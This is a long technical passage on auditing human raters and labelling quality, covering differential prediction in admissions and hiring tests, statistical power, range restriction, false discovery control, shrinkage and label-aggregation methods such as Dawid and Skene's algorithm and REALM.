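The more varied group has higher sensitivity and positive predictive value if it has the higher value, and higher specificity and negative predictive value if it has the lower value. The original paper had assigned the advantage in specificity and negative predictive value to the less varied group. It had also set the cutoff to zero, which made it seem that only the ratio of the average to the standard deviation mattered.

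Heesen and Romeijn also showed that the conflict arises for a broad class of single-peaked distributions, not just bell curves, provided that the two groups' distributions have the same general shape and the chance of a flag rises with the true level. An exponential upper tail is a partial exception. Sensitivity can then be equal in both groups, because harmful items have the same mix of levels wherever the average lies, but the predictive values still differ.

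Borsboom and colleagues' remedy is to measure more precisely near the cutoff. For labels, a team could send borderline items to extra raters, which would not require a different rule for each kind of content. If this raised accuracy on borderline items from 84% to 95% in the example, the gap in sensitivity between jokes and threats would fall from 8.4 percentage points to 1.8.

### Testing measurement and prediction together

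Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019), in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, tested both kinds of invariance at once. Millsap, who died in 2014, was one of the authors. They used the data that Aguinis and Culpepper later reanalysed, comparing Black and Hispanic college students with white ones. They treated the reading, mathematics and writing parts of the SAT as measures of one underlying ability, $\theta$. In simplified form, their equations were

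$$\text{mathematics score} = \nu + \lambda\theta + \gamma G + e$$
$$\text{college grade} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\theta + \beta_2G + \beta_3\theta G + u$$

where $G$ is 1 for the minority group and 0 for white students. If $\gamma$ is not zero, equally able students from the two groups get different mathematics scores on average. If $\beta_2$ or $\beta_3$ is not zero, equally able students earn different college grades.

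$\theta$ can't be observed directly, so the researchers used the reading score as an anchor and assumed that it measured $\theta$ the same way in each group. Random error in the reading score would still distort the results, so they used *two-stage least squares*, which first predicts the reading score from the other parts of the test and then uses the predicted score in place of $\theta$. This removes the distortion if errors on the different parts are unrelated.

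Black students scored 0.35 standard deviations lower in mathematics, on average, than white students of the same estimated ability. For Hispanic students the difference was 0.19, and the differences in writing were small for both groups. Culpepper and colleagues caution that the mathematics test may not be the cause. If schools left Black students further behind in mathematics than in reading, an analysis anchored on reading would give the same result.

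Aguinis and Culpepper noted that many differences in predicted college grades stopped being significant after the correction for random error. But the average difference between Black and white students only fell from 0.19 to 0.17 grade points, so some of the lost significance may reflect less precise estimates. A standard check of the method's assumptions also failed in about 9% of comparisons, at a threshold where chance alone would make it fail in 1%.

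Differences in predicted grades were more common at colleges where the mathematics scores also showed a significant difference. For Black and white students, they appeared in 66% of those comparisons and 34% of the others. Culpepper and colleagues take this as evidence that unequal measurement causes some of the unequal prediction. But larger colleges would be more likely to produce significant results on both tests, which could explain some of the association.

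An auditor of labels could use three raters in place of the three parts of the SAT to help detect shared biases that tests of invariance miss. If all three raters overrate confident answers by the same amount, $\gamma$ will be zero for every rater. But confident answers will be correct less often than hesitant ones of the same estimated quality, so $\beta_2$ will reveal the problem, as long as the criterion doesn't have the same bias. The method still can't separate a shared bias from a flaw in the criterion.

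A joint test needs more than one rater. Olivera Aguilar simulated scores that were biased by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Even with a sample of 20,000, Millsap's test with one score and one criterion rejected equal measurement about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. The model could fit the biased data with a negative error variance for the score, which is impossible but can serve as a warning sign. With two scores and a sample of 500, the test detected the bias 89% of the time.

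### Which quantity to compare

Borsboom and colleagues think that the word "bias" should refer to unequal measurement, because a test with equal predictions can still give equally able people different scores. They also point out that predictions depend on which criterion a researcher chooses and when they measure it. Others reply that employers and colleges make decisions from observed scores, so the predictions from those scores are what matter. Which definition is better for an auditor depends on the purpose of the audit.

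| Purpose | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Deciding what to do with a labelled item | Predictive values, calculated separately for each kind of content |
| Checking whether a rater treats two kinds of content alike | Labels on items whose true levels are known to be equal |
| Choosing or training raters | Skill and threshold, measured on the same items |

The first two purposes can conflict. A platform that removes posts with more than a 50% chance of being harmful would remove the medical posts that A flags and leave up the recipes. This makes sense if the aim is to estimate risk, but it could treat two equally harmful posts differently because of their subject. Borsboom and colleagues quote the statistician Howard Wainer, who distinguishes tests used for measurement, such as medical diagnosis, from tests used as contests, such as college admission. He thinks group averages may inform a diagnosis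 but should not decide a contest. Whether removing a post is more like a diagnosis or a contest is a question of policy.

The conflict disappears when two raters label the same items, because the average true level is the same for both. If their prediction lines differ by more than chance, the raters must be measuring differently. If the raters label different queues, the auditor should first use each rater's sensitivity and specificity to recalculate both raters' predictive values for a common queue. Otherwise rater A, whose flags on recipes are correct 16% of the time, would look worse than rater B, whose flags are correct 47% of the time in a queue where a fifth of the items are harmful.

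## Statistical errors that create or hide differences between raters

An auditor who compares the right quantity can still get the wrong answer if the checked labels are too few or too noisy. The best-documented case is research on hiring tests. For about forty years, studies mostly found equal slopes but unequal intercepts, which made predictions too high for minority applicants. The pattern appeared in the United States, the Netherlands, Israel and South Africa, and a professional society included it in its guidelines on choosing employees. In 2010, Aguinis and colleagues argued that the usual method tends to produce this pattern whether or not it is real.

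### Studies too small to find unequal slopes

The *power* of a statistical test is the chance that it detects a real difference. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Most hiring studies were unlikely to reach that for differences in slope because their samples were small. The median sample was 68 people in a review of 406 studies published between 1954 and 1969, and 113 in a later set from 1983 to 1994.

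Even a large study can have low power. In 1999, Rotundo and Sackett compared 17,020 white workers with 1,212 Black workers who had taken the General Aptitude Test Battery. They found no difference in slopes and suspected that their power was reasonably high. Test scores correlated with supervisors' ratings at 0.15 for the white workers and 0.10 for the Black workers. Aguinis and colleagues calculated that if this difference were real, a study of that size would detect it only 10% of the time. Raising the power to 80% would require 90,000 white workers, 32,000 Black workers, and supervisors' ratings with a reliability of 0.90 instead of 0.52.

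The calculation depends partly on guesses, because Rotundo and Sackett did not report the reliability of the ratings or how selectively employers hired. It shows only that the study could not have settled whether the slopes differed. The National Academies' pooled analysis of 72 studies of the same test is more direct evidence of a small difference.

Aguinis and colleagues also simulated hiring studies under 3,185,000 combinations of conditions, with 5,000 samples for each combination. Each sample had 100 to 1,000 people. The conditions varied in how reliable the scores and ratings were, how many people belonged to the minority group, how far apart the groups' average scores were, and how selectively employers hired.

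When the slopes truly differed, the slope test detected the difference 56% of the time on average. The estimated effect, measured as the share of variation it explained, was 16% of its true size. The intercept test overestimated the effect by 69% on average, and when the groups did not differ at all, its false positive rate was 9% instead of the intended 5%. Averaged over the other conditions, the intercept test had 90% power with about 200 people, while the slope test had less than 80% power with 1,000.

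These averages show that even if many published studies find equal slopes and unequal intercepts, that is weak evidence about whether the slopes are really equal. The averages don't measure how often published studies reached wrong conclusions, because they give mild and extreme conditions equal weight.

### How many checked labels an audit needs

Differences between raters are often larger than those between groups of job applicants, but an audit of raters may have far fewer data. To tell apart two raters with true accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, with 80% power and a 5% significance level, the auditor needs about

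$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

checked labels from each rater.

| True accuracies | Checked labels needed from each rater |
|---|---|
| 85% and 65% | about 70 |
| 85% and 75% | about 250 |
| 85% and 80% | about 900 |

Halving the difference in accuracy between two raters roughly quadruples the number of checked labels needed to detect it. With 50 checked labels per rater, an audit has about a 24% chance of distinguishing 85% accuracy from 75%. The observed gap would have to reach about 16 points to be statistically significant, so an audit this small can detect the true ten-point gap only by overstating it.

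Comparing each rater with the average of a large pool takes fewer checks than comparing raters in pairs, because the average is known much more precisely. If the pool averages 85%, about 113 checks give the auditor 80% power to detect a rater whose true accuracy is 75%.

### Errors that hide a difference

**Unequal numbers.** A comparison between groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ is about as precise as one between two equal groups of size

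$$\frac{2n_1n_2}{n_1+n_2}$$

Comparing Rotundo and Sackett's groups of 17,020 and 1,212 workers is about as precise as comparing two groups of 2,263 each. Adding more white workers would hardly have helped, because this equivalent group size cannot exceed twice the size of the smaller group. Comparing a rater who has 1,000 checked labels with one who has 50 is about as precise as comparing two raters with 95 each. Splitting the same 1,050 checks evenly would give each rater 525.

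**Error in the criterion.** When the criterion is a score, random error in it leaves the slope unchanged on average but scatters the points around the line, so the auditor needs more points. When the criterion is a yes-or-no fact, random error also shrinks the difference between raters. Suppose specialists mislabel 10% of items at random. A rater who is right 85% of the time will appear right 78% of the time, and one who is right 75% of the time will appear right 70%. The gap falls from ten points to eight, and the number of checks needed per rater rises from 250 to about 470.

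Errors of this size are plausible when the criterion consists of human judgements. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) describes safety ratings of 990 chatbot conversations and warns that a majority verdict may be unreliable for many conversations if only a few people rate each one. Nineteen raters took part in two rounds of the project and answered some of the same questions twice. Eleven of them contradicted themselves at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times.

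Random error in a rater's scores flattens the slope when those scores are used to predict the truth. If the true slopes for two kinds of content are 1.0 and 0.7, and the scores have a reliability of 0.8 for both, the observed slopes will be about 0.80 and 0.56, which narrows the gap from 0.30 to 0.24. If the scores are noisier for one kind of content than for the other, the observed slopes can differ even when the true slopes are equal. A difference in slope that arises this way between two raters is a real finding, because the noisier rater's labels predict the truth less well.

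**Restricted range.** A narrow range of items weakens correlations, as it did for rater G in the queue of similar posts, and makes unequal slopes harder to detect. Labelling teams often narrow the range by dropping items on which raters disagree. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which presents a benchmark for reward models, reports removing 15% of the samples because the raters could not agree on the better output. This may make a cleaner benchmark, but it removes the items that would have distinguished good raters from poor ones.

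In the extreme case, where two raters are scored only on the items they agree on, the difference between them disappears. They are either both right or both wrong on each of those items, so their accuracy has to be the same. For example, suppose rater A is right on 90% of 1,000 items and rater B on 78%. If they make mistakes independently, they agree on about 724 items, and both score 97% on those.

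Test questions with obvious answers have a similar effect. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies check whether paid raters are making an effort by hiding *golden questions*, whose answers the company already knows, among the normal work. These should look like the other questions, and their answers should be highly certain because people can reasonably disagree about most preference questions. In experiments with online workers, golden questions revealed the raters' behaviour better than traditional checks that instruct people to give a particular answer.

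Golden questions with highly certain answers are sensible for catching raters who click at random, but less useful for measuring skill. A careful novice and an expert might both get 99% of them right and still differ by 20 percentage points on difficult items. An audit of skill therefore needs difficult items too, with specialists to settle the answers.

### Errors that create a difference

Restricted range can also create a difference when it affects one group more than another. Roth, Le and colleagues (2014) examined how this happens in hiring in *Differential Validity for Cognitive Ability Tests in Employment and Educational Settings*. If an employer applies one cut-off to two groups with different average scores, the group with the lower average is left with a narrower range of scores. In data on more than 100,000 applicants to a large federal agency, selecting the top 40% reduced the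 spread of scores to 26% of its original size for white applicants and 15% for Black applicants.

A narrower spread lowers the correlation. If selection reduces the standard deviation of the scores to a fraction $u$ of its original value, a true correlation $r$ becomes

$$r' = \frac{ur}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

In one of Roth and colleagues' simulations, scores correlated with job performance at 0.30 for both white and Black applicants. Hiring only the top half of applicants restricted the range of scores, and the correlations fell to 0.20 for white employees and 0.15 for Black employees. An earlier analysis of real employment data had found correlations of 0.19 and 0.16, so restricted range could explain most or all of that difference. It could not explain the much larger difference in military data, where the correlations were 0.34 and 0.17.

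The usual correction for range restriction can leave a false difference between groups. Selection had reduced the spread of scores to 63% of its original size for white employees, 49% for Black employees and 59% overall. When Roth and colleagues corrected both groups with the overall figure, the correlations were 0.32 for white employees and 0.25 for Black employees. Both returned to 0.30 only when they corrected each group with its own figure.

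Auditing only high-scoring posts can make a rater seem less accurate on one topic than on another. If medical posts score higher on average than recipes, the checked recipes will cover a narrower range of scores, and the rater will seem worse at judging recipes. Comparing slopes instead of correlations largely avoids this, provided that the relationship between the scores and the audit results is a straight line, the errors are equally large at every score, and the choice of posts to check depended only on the scores.

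Comparing slopes does not solve every problem caused by selection. Two lines with different slopes may cross at a low score, so that one is above the other across the whole range the auditor can see. An intercept test, which assumes parallel lines, will then tend to show a gap. In an additional simulation by Aguinis and colleagues, with 1,000 people and only the top 40% of scores retained, the intercept test gave false positives up to 82% of the time.

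When scores contain random error, groups with different average levels show false intercept differences even without selection. Aguinis and colleagues calculated how often this would happen with a test reliability of 0.80, a one-standard-deviation gap between the groups' averages, and a minority group making up a fifth of the sample. The false-alarm rate was 11.7% with 250 people and 45.8% with 1,500, against a nominal 5%.

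They attribute the second figure to "chance alone", but chance would produce false alarms at the same 5% rate in a sample of any size. The rate rises because the prediction lines for noisy scores really do differ, as Kelley's formula implies, and the test detects that difference more often in a larger sample. The finding is correct about prediction, and becomes a false alarm only if the auditor concludes that the rater treats the two kinds of content differently. Checking more items will therefore make this mistake more likely, while using more reliable scores will make it less likely.

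### Whether a difference carries over to other sites

A difference that is real at one college or labelling vendor may be absent at another. *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing* looked for such variation in data from 176 American colleges. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2016) predicted first-year grades from high-school grades and the three parts of the SAT, and compared women with men, Black students with white students, and Hispanic students with white students.

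The researchers adjusted for differences between entering classes in sample size, group proportions, gaps between group averages, and the spread of scores. After these adjustments, thirteen of fifteen tests still showed more variation between classes than chance would explain. Between 3% and 34% of the variation remained unexplained, depending on the comparison. The researchers concluded that differential prediction does not generalise, and that an average across colleges can hide predictions that are too high for a group in some classes and too low in others.

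*On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors* concluded the opposite, that the long-observed trends do generalise. The College Board, which runs the SAT, funded that work and supplied the data.

The two conclusions can be reconciled. In the 2016 analysis, Black students earned grades 0.19 points lower, on average, than white students with the same scores. This gap varied across classes with a standard deviation of about 0.09 points. If the gaps follow a bell curve, they have the same direction in about 98% of classes, but their size ranges from almost zero to nearly 0.4 points. The differences in slope were less consistent. For the SAT reading test, the difference between Black and white students averaged close to zero and was positive in some classes and negative in others. A developer could reasonably expect the intercept gap to have the same direction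 at a new college, but would have to measure its size there.

How researchers correct for restricted range can even affect whether a test appears to underestimate or overestimate a group's performance. Aguinis and Culpepper describe a dispute over tests for Hispanic job applicants. Berry and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the tests often predict lower performance than these applicants achieve. In 2023, Sackett, Zhang and Berry analysed 119 studies without correcting the gap in test scores for restricted range, and concluded that the predictions are too high. The two sides then argued over whether employees already in their jobs should count as a selected group.

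Differences between sites can also look like differences between groups. In *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools*, Mbekeani and Koretz studied 2011 graduates of New York City's public high schools. They point out that Black and Hispanic students may earn lower college grades than predicted partly because they attended schools whose graduates, whatever their race, do worse than predicted. Similarly, raters in one country may look less accurate because their vendor receives harder posts. An auditor can check this by comparing raters from different countries who work for the same vendor on the same kind of content.

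### Testing hundreds of raters

If an auditor tests 500 equally good raters at the 5% level, about 25 of them will look significantly worse than average by chance. Running more tests on each rater produces more false flags. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), which introduces a dataset of beauty ratings for images and videos, screened 145 raters with three criteria. It flagged anyone who, in any one domain, was unusually inconsistent, gave the same rating unusually often, or answered too fast, and it excluded 16 people.

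For the first two criteria, the limit was 2.5 standard deviations above the group's average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 0.6% of ordinary raters exceed such a limit. A project that applied two such limits in each of three domains would flag nearly 4% of ordinary raters by chance, or about five out of 145.

The developer needs to know how many of the flags are wrong. Suppose 50 of the 500 raters are weak and the test detects 80% of them. It flags 40 weak raters and about 22 of the 450 good ones, so more than a third of the flagged raters are good. The college data have a similar problem. The slopes for SAT mathematics differed significantly between Black and white students in 33 of 247 classes (13.4%), when chance alone could produce about 12. Aguinis and colleagues chose not to correct for this because the tests already had low power.

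Dividing the significance level by the number of tests is the strictest correction. With 500 raters, this lowers the level from 0.05 to 0.0001, which makes even one false flag unlikely. But it also makes unreliable raters harder to catch. With 113 checks, the chance of catching a rater who is 75% accurate falls from 80% to only about a quarter.

*False discovery control* instead limits the average share of flags that are false. In the most common version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the auditor calculates a *p-value* for each rater, the chance that an ordinary rater would do at least this badly. The auditor then sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position $k$ with

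$$\frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the tolerated share of false flags. With 500 raters and a $q$ of 10%, the limit is 0.0002 for the smallest p-value, 0.0004 for the second smallest, and so on. The auditor finds the last p-value that is within its limit and flags that rater and everyone earlier in the list. If the 30th p-value is 0.005, it is within its limit of 0.006. If no later one is, the auditor flags 30 raters. Over many audits, no more than about 10% of such flags will be false on average, provided that the tests are independent. The guarantee also holds for some kinds of positive dependence.

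### Shrinkage and retests

A flag does not say how bad a rater is, and the raw score usually exaggerates it. Suppose a rater gets 12 of 20 checked labels right in a pool that averages 85%. *Shrinkage* combines the rater's own record with the pool's average, as the multilevel model did for slopes. If the average counts for as much as $w$ labels, the estimate is

$$\frac{\text{correct labels} + w \times \text{pool average}}{\text{checked labels} + w}$$

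With a weight of 40, the estimate is (12 + 34)/(20 + 40), or about 77%, compared with a raw figure of 60%. If the rater had got 120 of 200 right, the raw figure would be the same, but the estimate would fall to 64% because there would be much more evidence against the rater.

The weight depends on how much the raters truly differ. A weight of 40 suits a pool whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 5.6 points. The auditor can estimate that spread by taking the variance of the raw scores and subtracting the variance expected by chance. With 20 checks per rater, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 8 points. If the raw scores vary no more than that, the weight should be very large, and every rater's estimate will be close to the average.

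The estimate is 77%, but with this pool and this record, the rater's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 86%, so the rater might be ordinary. If a rater handles only long programs, the estimate should be shrunk toward the average for people who do the same work. Otherwise, shrinkage will make that rater look better than the evidence supports.

Shrinkage also gives this rater's expected score on a retest with new items of the same kind, which is 77% even if the rater has learned nothing since the first test. This is *regression to the mean*: people chosen for an extreme result partly owe it to luck, and the luck does not carry over to the next test. A manager who sends the 30 lowest scorers on a training course will usually see their scores rise and may credit the course. The top scorers will tend to score lower on a retest for the same reason, and if they received a bonus,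 the manager may blame it for the drop.

To find out whether the course works, the team can randomly choose half of the flagged raters to take it, then retest both halves. Both will regress towards the mean by about the same amount, so any difference between them beyond chance comes from the course.

### Labels that are not independent

The calculations above treat every checked label as a separate piece of evidence. But labels on the same item tend to be right or wrong together, because some items are misleading. Suppose 20 raters label the same ten medical posts, and their errors on a post correlate at 0.3. The 200 labels contain about as much information about how people judge medical posts as

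$$\frac{200}{1+(20-1)\times 0.3} \approx 30$$

independent labels. An auditor who counted them as 200 could easily mistake the quirks of ten posts for a weakness in medical advice. Adding posts would help far more than adding raters.

Shared items can reduce the number of checks needed to compare two raters. If a rater with 85% accuracy and one with 75% make many of their mistakes on the same items, exactly one of them might be right on only 20% of items. About 155 shared items would then be enough to tell them apart, instead of 250. The auditor has to use a test for paired data, such as McNemar's, which uses only the items on which exactly one rater is right.

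Labels by the same person are related too, since a strict rater is strict about many items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of ignoring this. They simulated comparisons of two AI models with human raters. One model's answers followed the raters' labels, and for the other they randomly altered 30% of those answers. For each simulated dataset, they drew items and raters at random from real data, with repeats allowed.

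One version of the analysis kept the same raters across all the items, while the other drew new raters for each item, as if nobody had labelled more than one item. With 5,000 labels from DICES, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.045 in the first version and 0.019 in the second. Ignoring the raters' identities therefore made the evidence look stronger than it was.

The effect was larger for a dataset of social media comments in which every comment in a batch of 20 had been labelled by the same people. When Pandita and colleagues took the batches into account, the number of labels needed for a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. They tried only a few totals, so the fivefold increase is approximate. Earlier estimates that also treated labels as independent are probably too low, even though some were already high. For example, *How Many Ratings per Item are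 Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) concluded that a test set with 1,000 items needs at least 25 raters per item to compare two similar models on one common measure of error.

An auditor can avoid the problem by fitting a multilevel model with terms for both raters and items, or by resampling whole raters and whole items as Pandita and colleagues did. Both methods require a permanent identifier for each rater, which many published datasets omit.

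### A checklist for designing an audit

1. Decide what the result will be used for, and how large a difference between raters would change that decision.
2. Choose the criterion. Have two specialists judge some of the items separately to see how often they disagree.
3. Calculate how many checked labels each rater needs to reveal that difference. Allow for errors in the criterion and for labels that share an item.
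4. Draw items at random from the raters' normal work, including items they passed and items on which they disagreed.
5. Give the raters the same items where possible, and divide the checks evenly between them.
6. Write down the comparisons, the exclusion rules and the tolerated share of false flags before looking at the results.
7. Test slopes before intercepts. Report the size of each difference after shrinkage, with its margin of error.
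8. Retest flagged raters on new items before retraining or removing anyone.
9. Repeat the audit at a second vendor, or in a later month, before applying its results there.

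## Estimating reliability without a ground truth

Checking labels is expensive, so statisticians have looked for ways to estimate each rater's accuracy from the labels alone. Most of the resulting scores estimate how often a rater is right, although developers often call them reliability scores. Each method replaces the missing truth with a guess, such as the majority label, and its scores can be badly wrong if that guess is wrong.

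### Dawid and Skene's method

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known method in 1979. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, set out its steps:

1. Guess the true label of every item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as the truth, and calculate how often each rater gives each label to items of each true kind.
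3. Use these rates to revise the guesses, which now become probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle.

In step 3, the probability that an item's true label is $t$ is

$$P(t \mid \text{labels}) = \frac{\pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,y_j}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t',y_j}}$$

where $\pi_t$ is the share of items with true label $t$, $y_j$ is rater $j$'s label, and $C^{(j)}_{t,y}$ is the chance that rater $j$ gives label $y$ when the truth is $t$. Multiplying the chances together assumes that raters make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed.

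Suppose raters Q, R and S each label the same 1,000 posts, half of which are harmful. Q is right 90% of the time, R 80% and S 60%, but the auditor doesn't know these rates. If their mistakes are independent, we can expect all three to agree on 440 posts, S to disagree with the other two on 300, R on 140 and Q on 120.

Judged by the majority vote, Q is right 88% of the time, R 86% and S 70%. Now take a post that Q flags and the other two pass. The first guess was that it is harmless. The revised odds that it is harmful are

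$$\frac{0.88}{0.12}\times\frac{0.14}{0.86}\times\frac{0.30}{0.70} \approx 0.51$$

which is a probability of 34%. The majority is still more likely to be right, but no longer certain to be.

| Who disagrees | Posts | Chance that the majority is right, after one round | How often it really is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 440 | 99% | 98% |
| S | 300 | 95% | 96% |
| R | 140 | 74% | 77% |
| Q | 120 | 66% | 40% |

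Recalculating the raters' accuracy with these probabilities gives 86% for Q, 84% for R and 63% for S. Further rounds slowly bring the estimates closer to the true figures, and the method eventually uses Q's rating when Q disagrees with both of the others.

It can do this because independent raters reveal their accuracy by how often they agree. In this example, two raters with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ agree with probability $a$, where

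$$2a - 1 = (2p_1-1)(2p_2-1)$$

Raters Q and R agree on 74% of posts, Q and S on 58%, and R and S on 56%. Accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60% fit all three figures, but so do accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% with every true label reversed. The raters' labels alone don't distinguish the two solutions. Starting from the majority vote leads to the first solution, which is correct if most raters are right more often than not.

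### When two raters share a blind spot

Suppose T, U and V label another 1,000 posts, of which 400 are harmful. Half of the harmful posts are politely worded but dangerous medical advice. T labels every post correctly. U and V label all 200 pieces of dangerous advice as harmless and get everything else right.

The majority vote labels those 200 posts harmless, so U and V appear perfect, while T appears to have wrongly flagged 200 of 800 harmless posts, a specificity of 75%. The next round changes nothing, because two raters with no apparent errors outweigh T. U and V actually miss half of the harmful posts, while T misses none.

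The method marks T down because it assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If U and V each missed half of the harmful posts independently, they would disagree on about 200 of them. They never disagree, so the method rates both as accurate. Labelling more posts of the same kind would only increase the statistical confidence in that result. Wen and colleagues' experiments with persuasive answers show that raters can share mistakes on this scale.

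### Newer methods

Dawid and Skene's method gives a rater the same error rates on easy and hard items. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, address this with models from school testing. In their simplest model, the log odds that a rater labels an item correctly equal the rater's ability minus the item's difficulty. They fitted such models to six datasets twice, once with the true labels and once without, and the two sets of estimates correlated closely on most datasets. Recovering the estimates without the true labels became harder as they added more properties to estimate. Their method starts from the majority vote, so it works best where the majority is usually right.

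These methods need several labels for each item. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, avoid that by using the language model they are training to supply the guess. For an item with $K$ possible labels, they assume that rater $j$ gives label $y$ with probability

$$\beta_j\,P_{\text{model}}(y) + \frac{1-\beta_j}{K}$$

A rater with $\beta_j = 1$ labels items as the model would, and one with $\beta_j = 0$ guesses at random. Training adjusts the model and every rater's $\beta_j$ together. If a rater's labels keep disagreeing with the model's predictions, their $\beta_j$ falls and their labels have less influence.

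Ghiasvand and colleagues tested whether $\beta_j$ recovers raters' true reliability by simulating pools of three raters on five sets of questions. The learned values ranked the raters correctly every time. On the four sets with three to five choices per question, the values ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 for raters who were right 90% of the time and from 0.33 to 0.82 for raters who were right half the time.

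On the two-choice set, raters with 90% accuracy received $\beta_j$ estimates of only 0.28 to 0.44, which would imply an accuracy of 64% to 72%. The correct value is 0.8, because a rater who guesses at random still gets half of two-choice questions right. This underestimate matters for preference labels, which usually record a choice between two answers.

REALM also did well with real labels. In a test on personal attacks in comments, the researchers used the 150 workers who agreed most with the reference labels and the 150 who agreed least. With one label per comment, a model trained in the ordinary way was 84.7% accurate, and one trained with REALM was 92.4% accurate. With all the labels, REALM reached 93.5% and Dawid and Skene's method 91.6%. The gain would probably be smaller in an ordinary pool, which would have fewer extreme raters. On a dataset whose raters were all similarly good,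 REALM made almost no difference.

Dawid and Skene's method failed badly when two of three simulated raters were right only 10% of the time. On one set of four-choice questions, a model trained on the method's guesses scored 19.4%, worse than random guessing, while REALM scored 56.6%. REALM probably did better because its language model already had some information about the answers. The simulated mistakes didn't depend on what a text said, so these tests don't show what would happen if the same kind of writing misled most raters.

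A single $\beta_j$ also can't describe someone like rater M, who was good at judging insults and poor at judging medical advice. Ghiasvand and colleagues therefore offer a version with a separate $\beta_j$ for each subject. It improved the trained model in all 27 of their tests with three subjects.

Huang and colleagues apply Dawid and Skene's method to preferences, with three possible labels: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. A rater's score is the average of their estimated chances of correctly recognising each label. The 227 raters in MultiPref averaged 0.646, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. The lowest scores came mainly from people who had labelled very few items.

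The researchers' second dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its raters, so they treated the first label listed for each item as coming from one rater, the second as coming from another, and so on. The resulting scores don't measure any individual's reliability. The equations also contain no term for item difficulty, although the researchers suggest that their scores won't unfairly penalise people who label ambiguous items.

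Huang and colleagues tested their rater scores only indirectly, by training models. Their method improved 32 of 36 benchmark results, but it also discarded many disputed comparisons and gave more weight to those on which raters agreed. On MultiPref, it classed 29% of comparisons as ties and dropped them, compared with 12% under a simple vote. These changes could explain some of the improvement, so it is weak evidence that the scores identify the better raters. Checking the scores against a criterion would test this more directly.

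### Comparing raters with an expert or with themselves

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, ask how many items a company must check to find out whether a rater is paying attention. In their model, a rater treats a share $\eta$ of items carefully and flips a coin for the rest. People can legitimately prefer different answers, so even a careful rater won't always agree with an expert. If a share $p$ of people would prefer the first answer, and the expert would choose it with probability $p_e$, the rater and the expert agree with probability

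$$\frac{1}{2} + 2\eta\left(p-\frac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

When opinion is evenly divided, $p = 1/2$ and $\eta$ disappears from the result. The table compares a rater who is always careful with one who is careful on 80% of items, assuming the expert leans the same way as the public. The last column uses the earlier formula for 80% power.

| Share of people who prefer the same answer | Always careful: agreement with expert | Careful on 80%: agreement with expert | Checks needed from each rater |
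|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.5% | 82.4% | about 280 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 60.0% | about 6,000 |
| 55% | 50.5% | 50.4% | about 4 million |

Real datasets mix clear choices with close ones, and the clear ones provide most of the evidence. Liu and colleagues calculated the minimum number of checks needed per rater on four preference datasets, even for an ideal auditor who knew how the public would divide on each item. On three of them, the minimum was between 100 and 500. They point out that a company able to pay experts for that many checks could have the experts do the labelling.

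*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) describes a related problem that more labels don't solve. In the paper's model, the chance of preferring an answer depends on the gap in quality divided by the noise in the judgement. Doubling both leaves that chance the same, so two-choice labels alone can't distinguish a small difference judged carefully from a large one judged carelessly.

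Liu and colleagues propose giving raters some items twice. A careless rater repeats a label half the time, and a careful one does so with probability $1-\delta/2$, where $\delta$ allows for changes of mind. The overall chance of repeating a label is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{(1-\delta)\eta}{2}$$

Public opinion no longer appears in the formula. Distinguishing the two raters in the table would take about 160 repeated items if $\delta$ is 0.1, and about 1,250 if it is 0.5. The model also assumes that careless people answer at random. Someone who always picks the left-hand answer will pass the test unless the team swaps the order of the answers the second time.

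### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that careful raters always have a stable opinion to repeat. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when surveyed twice about the same political issue. They argue that some labels reflect no opinion, and others reflect one the rater made up on the spot.

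Researchers searched the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets for pairs of similar prompts scored by the same person. They measured similarity with a language model and called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| What people scored | a model's answer | the harm in a prompt |
| Minimum similarity of prompts | 0.9 | 0.7 |
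| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The PRISM figures are hard to interpret. A later check in the same paper, using the same thresholds, finds 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The similarity threshold also applies only to the prompts, and in 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs the answers were different, which is a good reason to score them differently.

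Only 44 of the pairs had the same prompt, answer and model. The two scores in each of these pairs differed by 35 points on average. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The paper does not report how many exact repeats received similar scores, so these cases show that large reversals happen but not how common they are.

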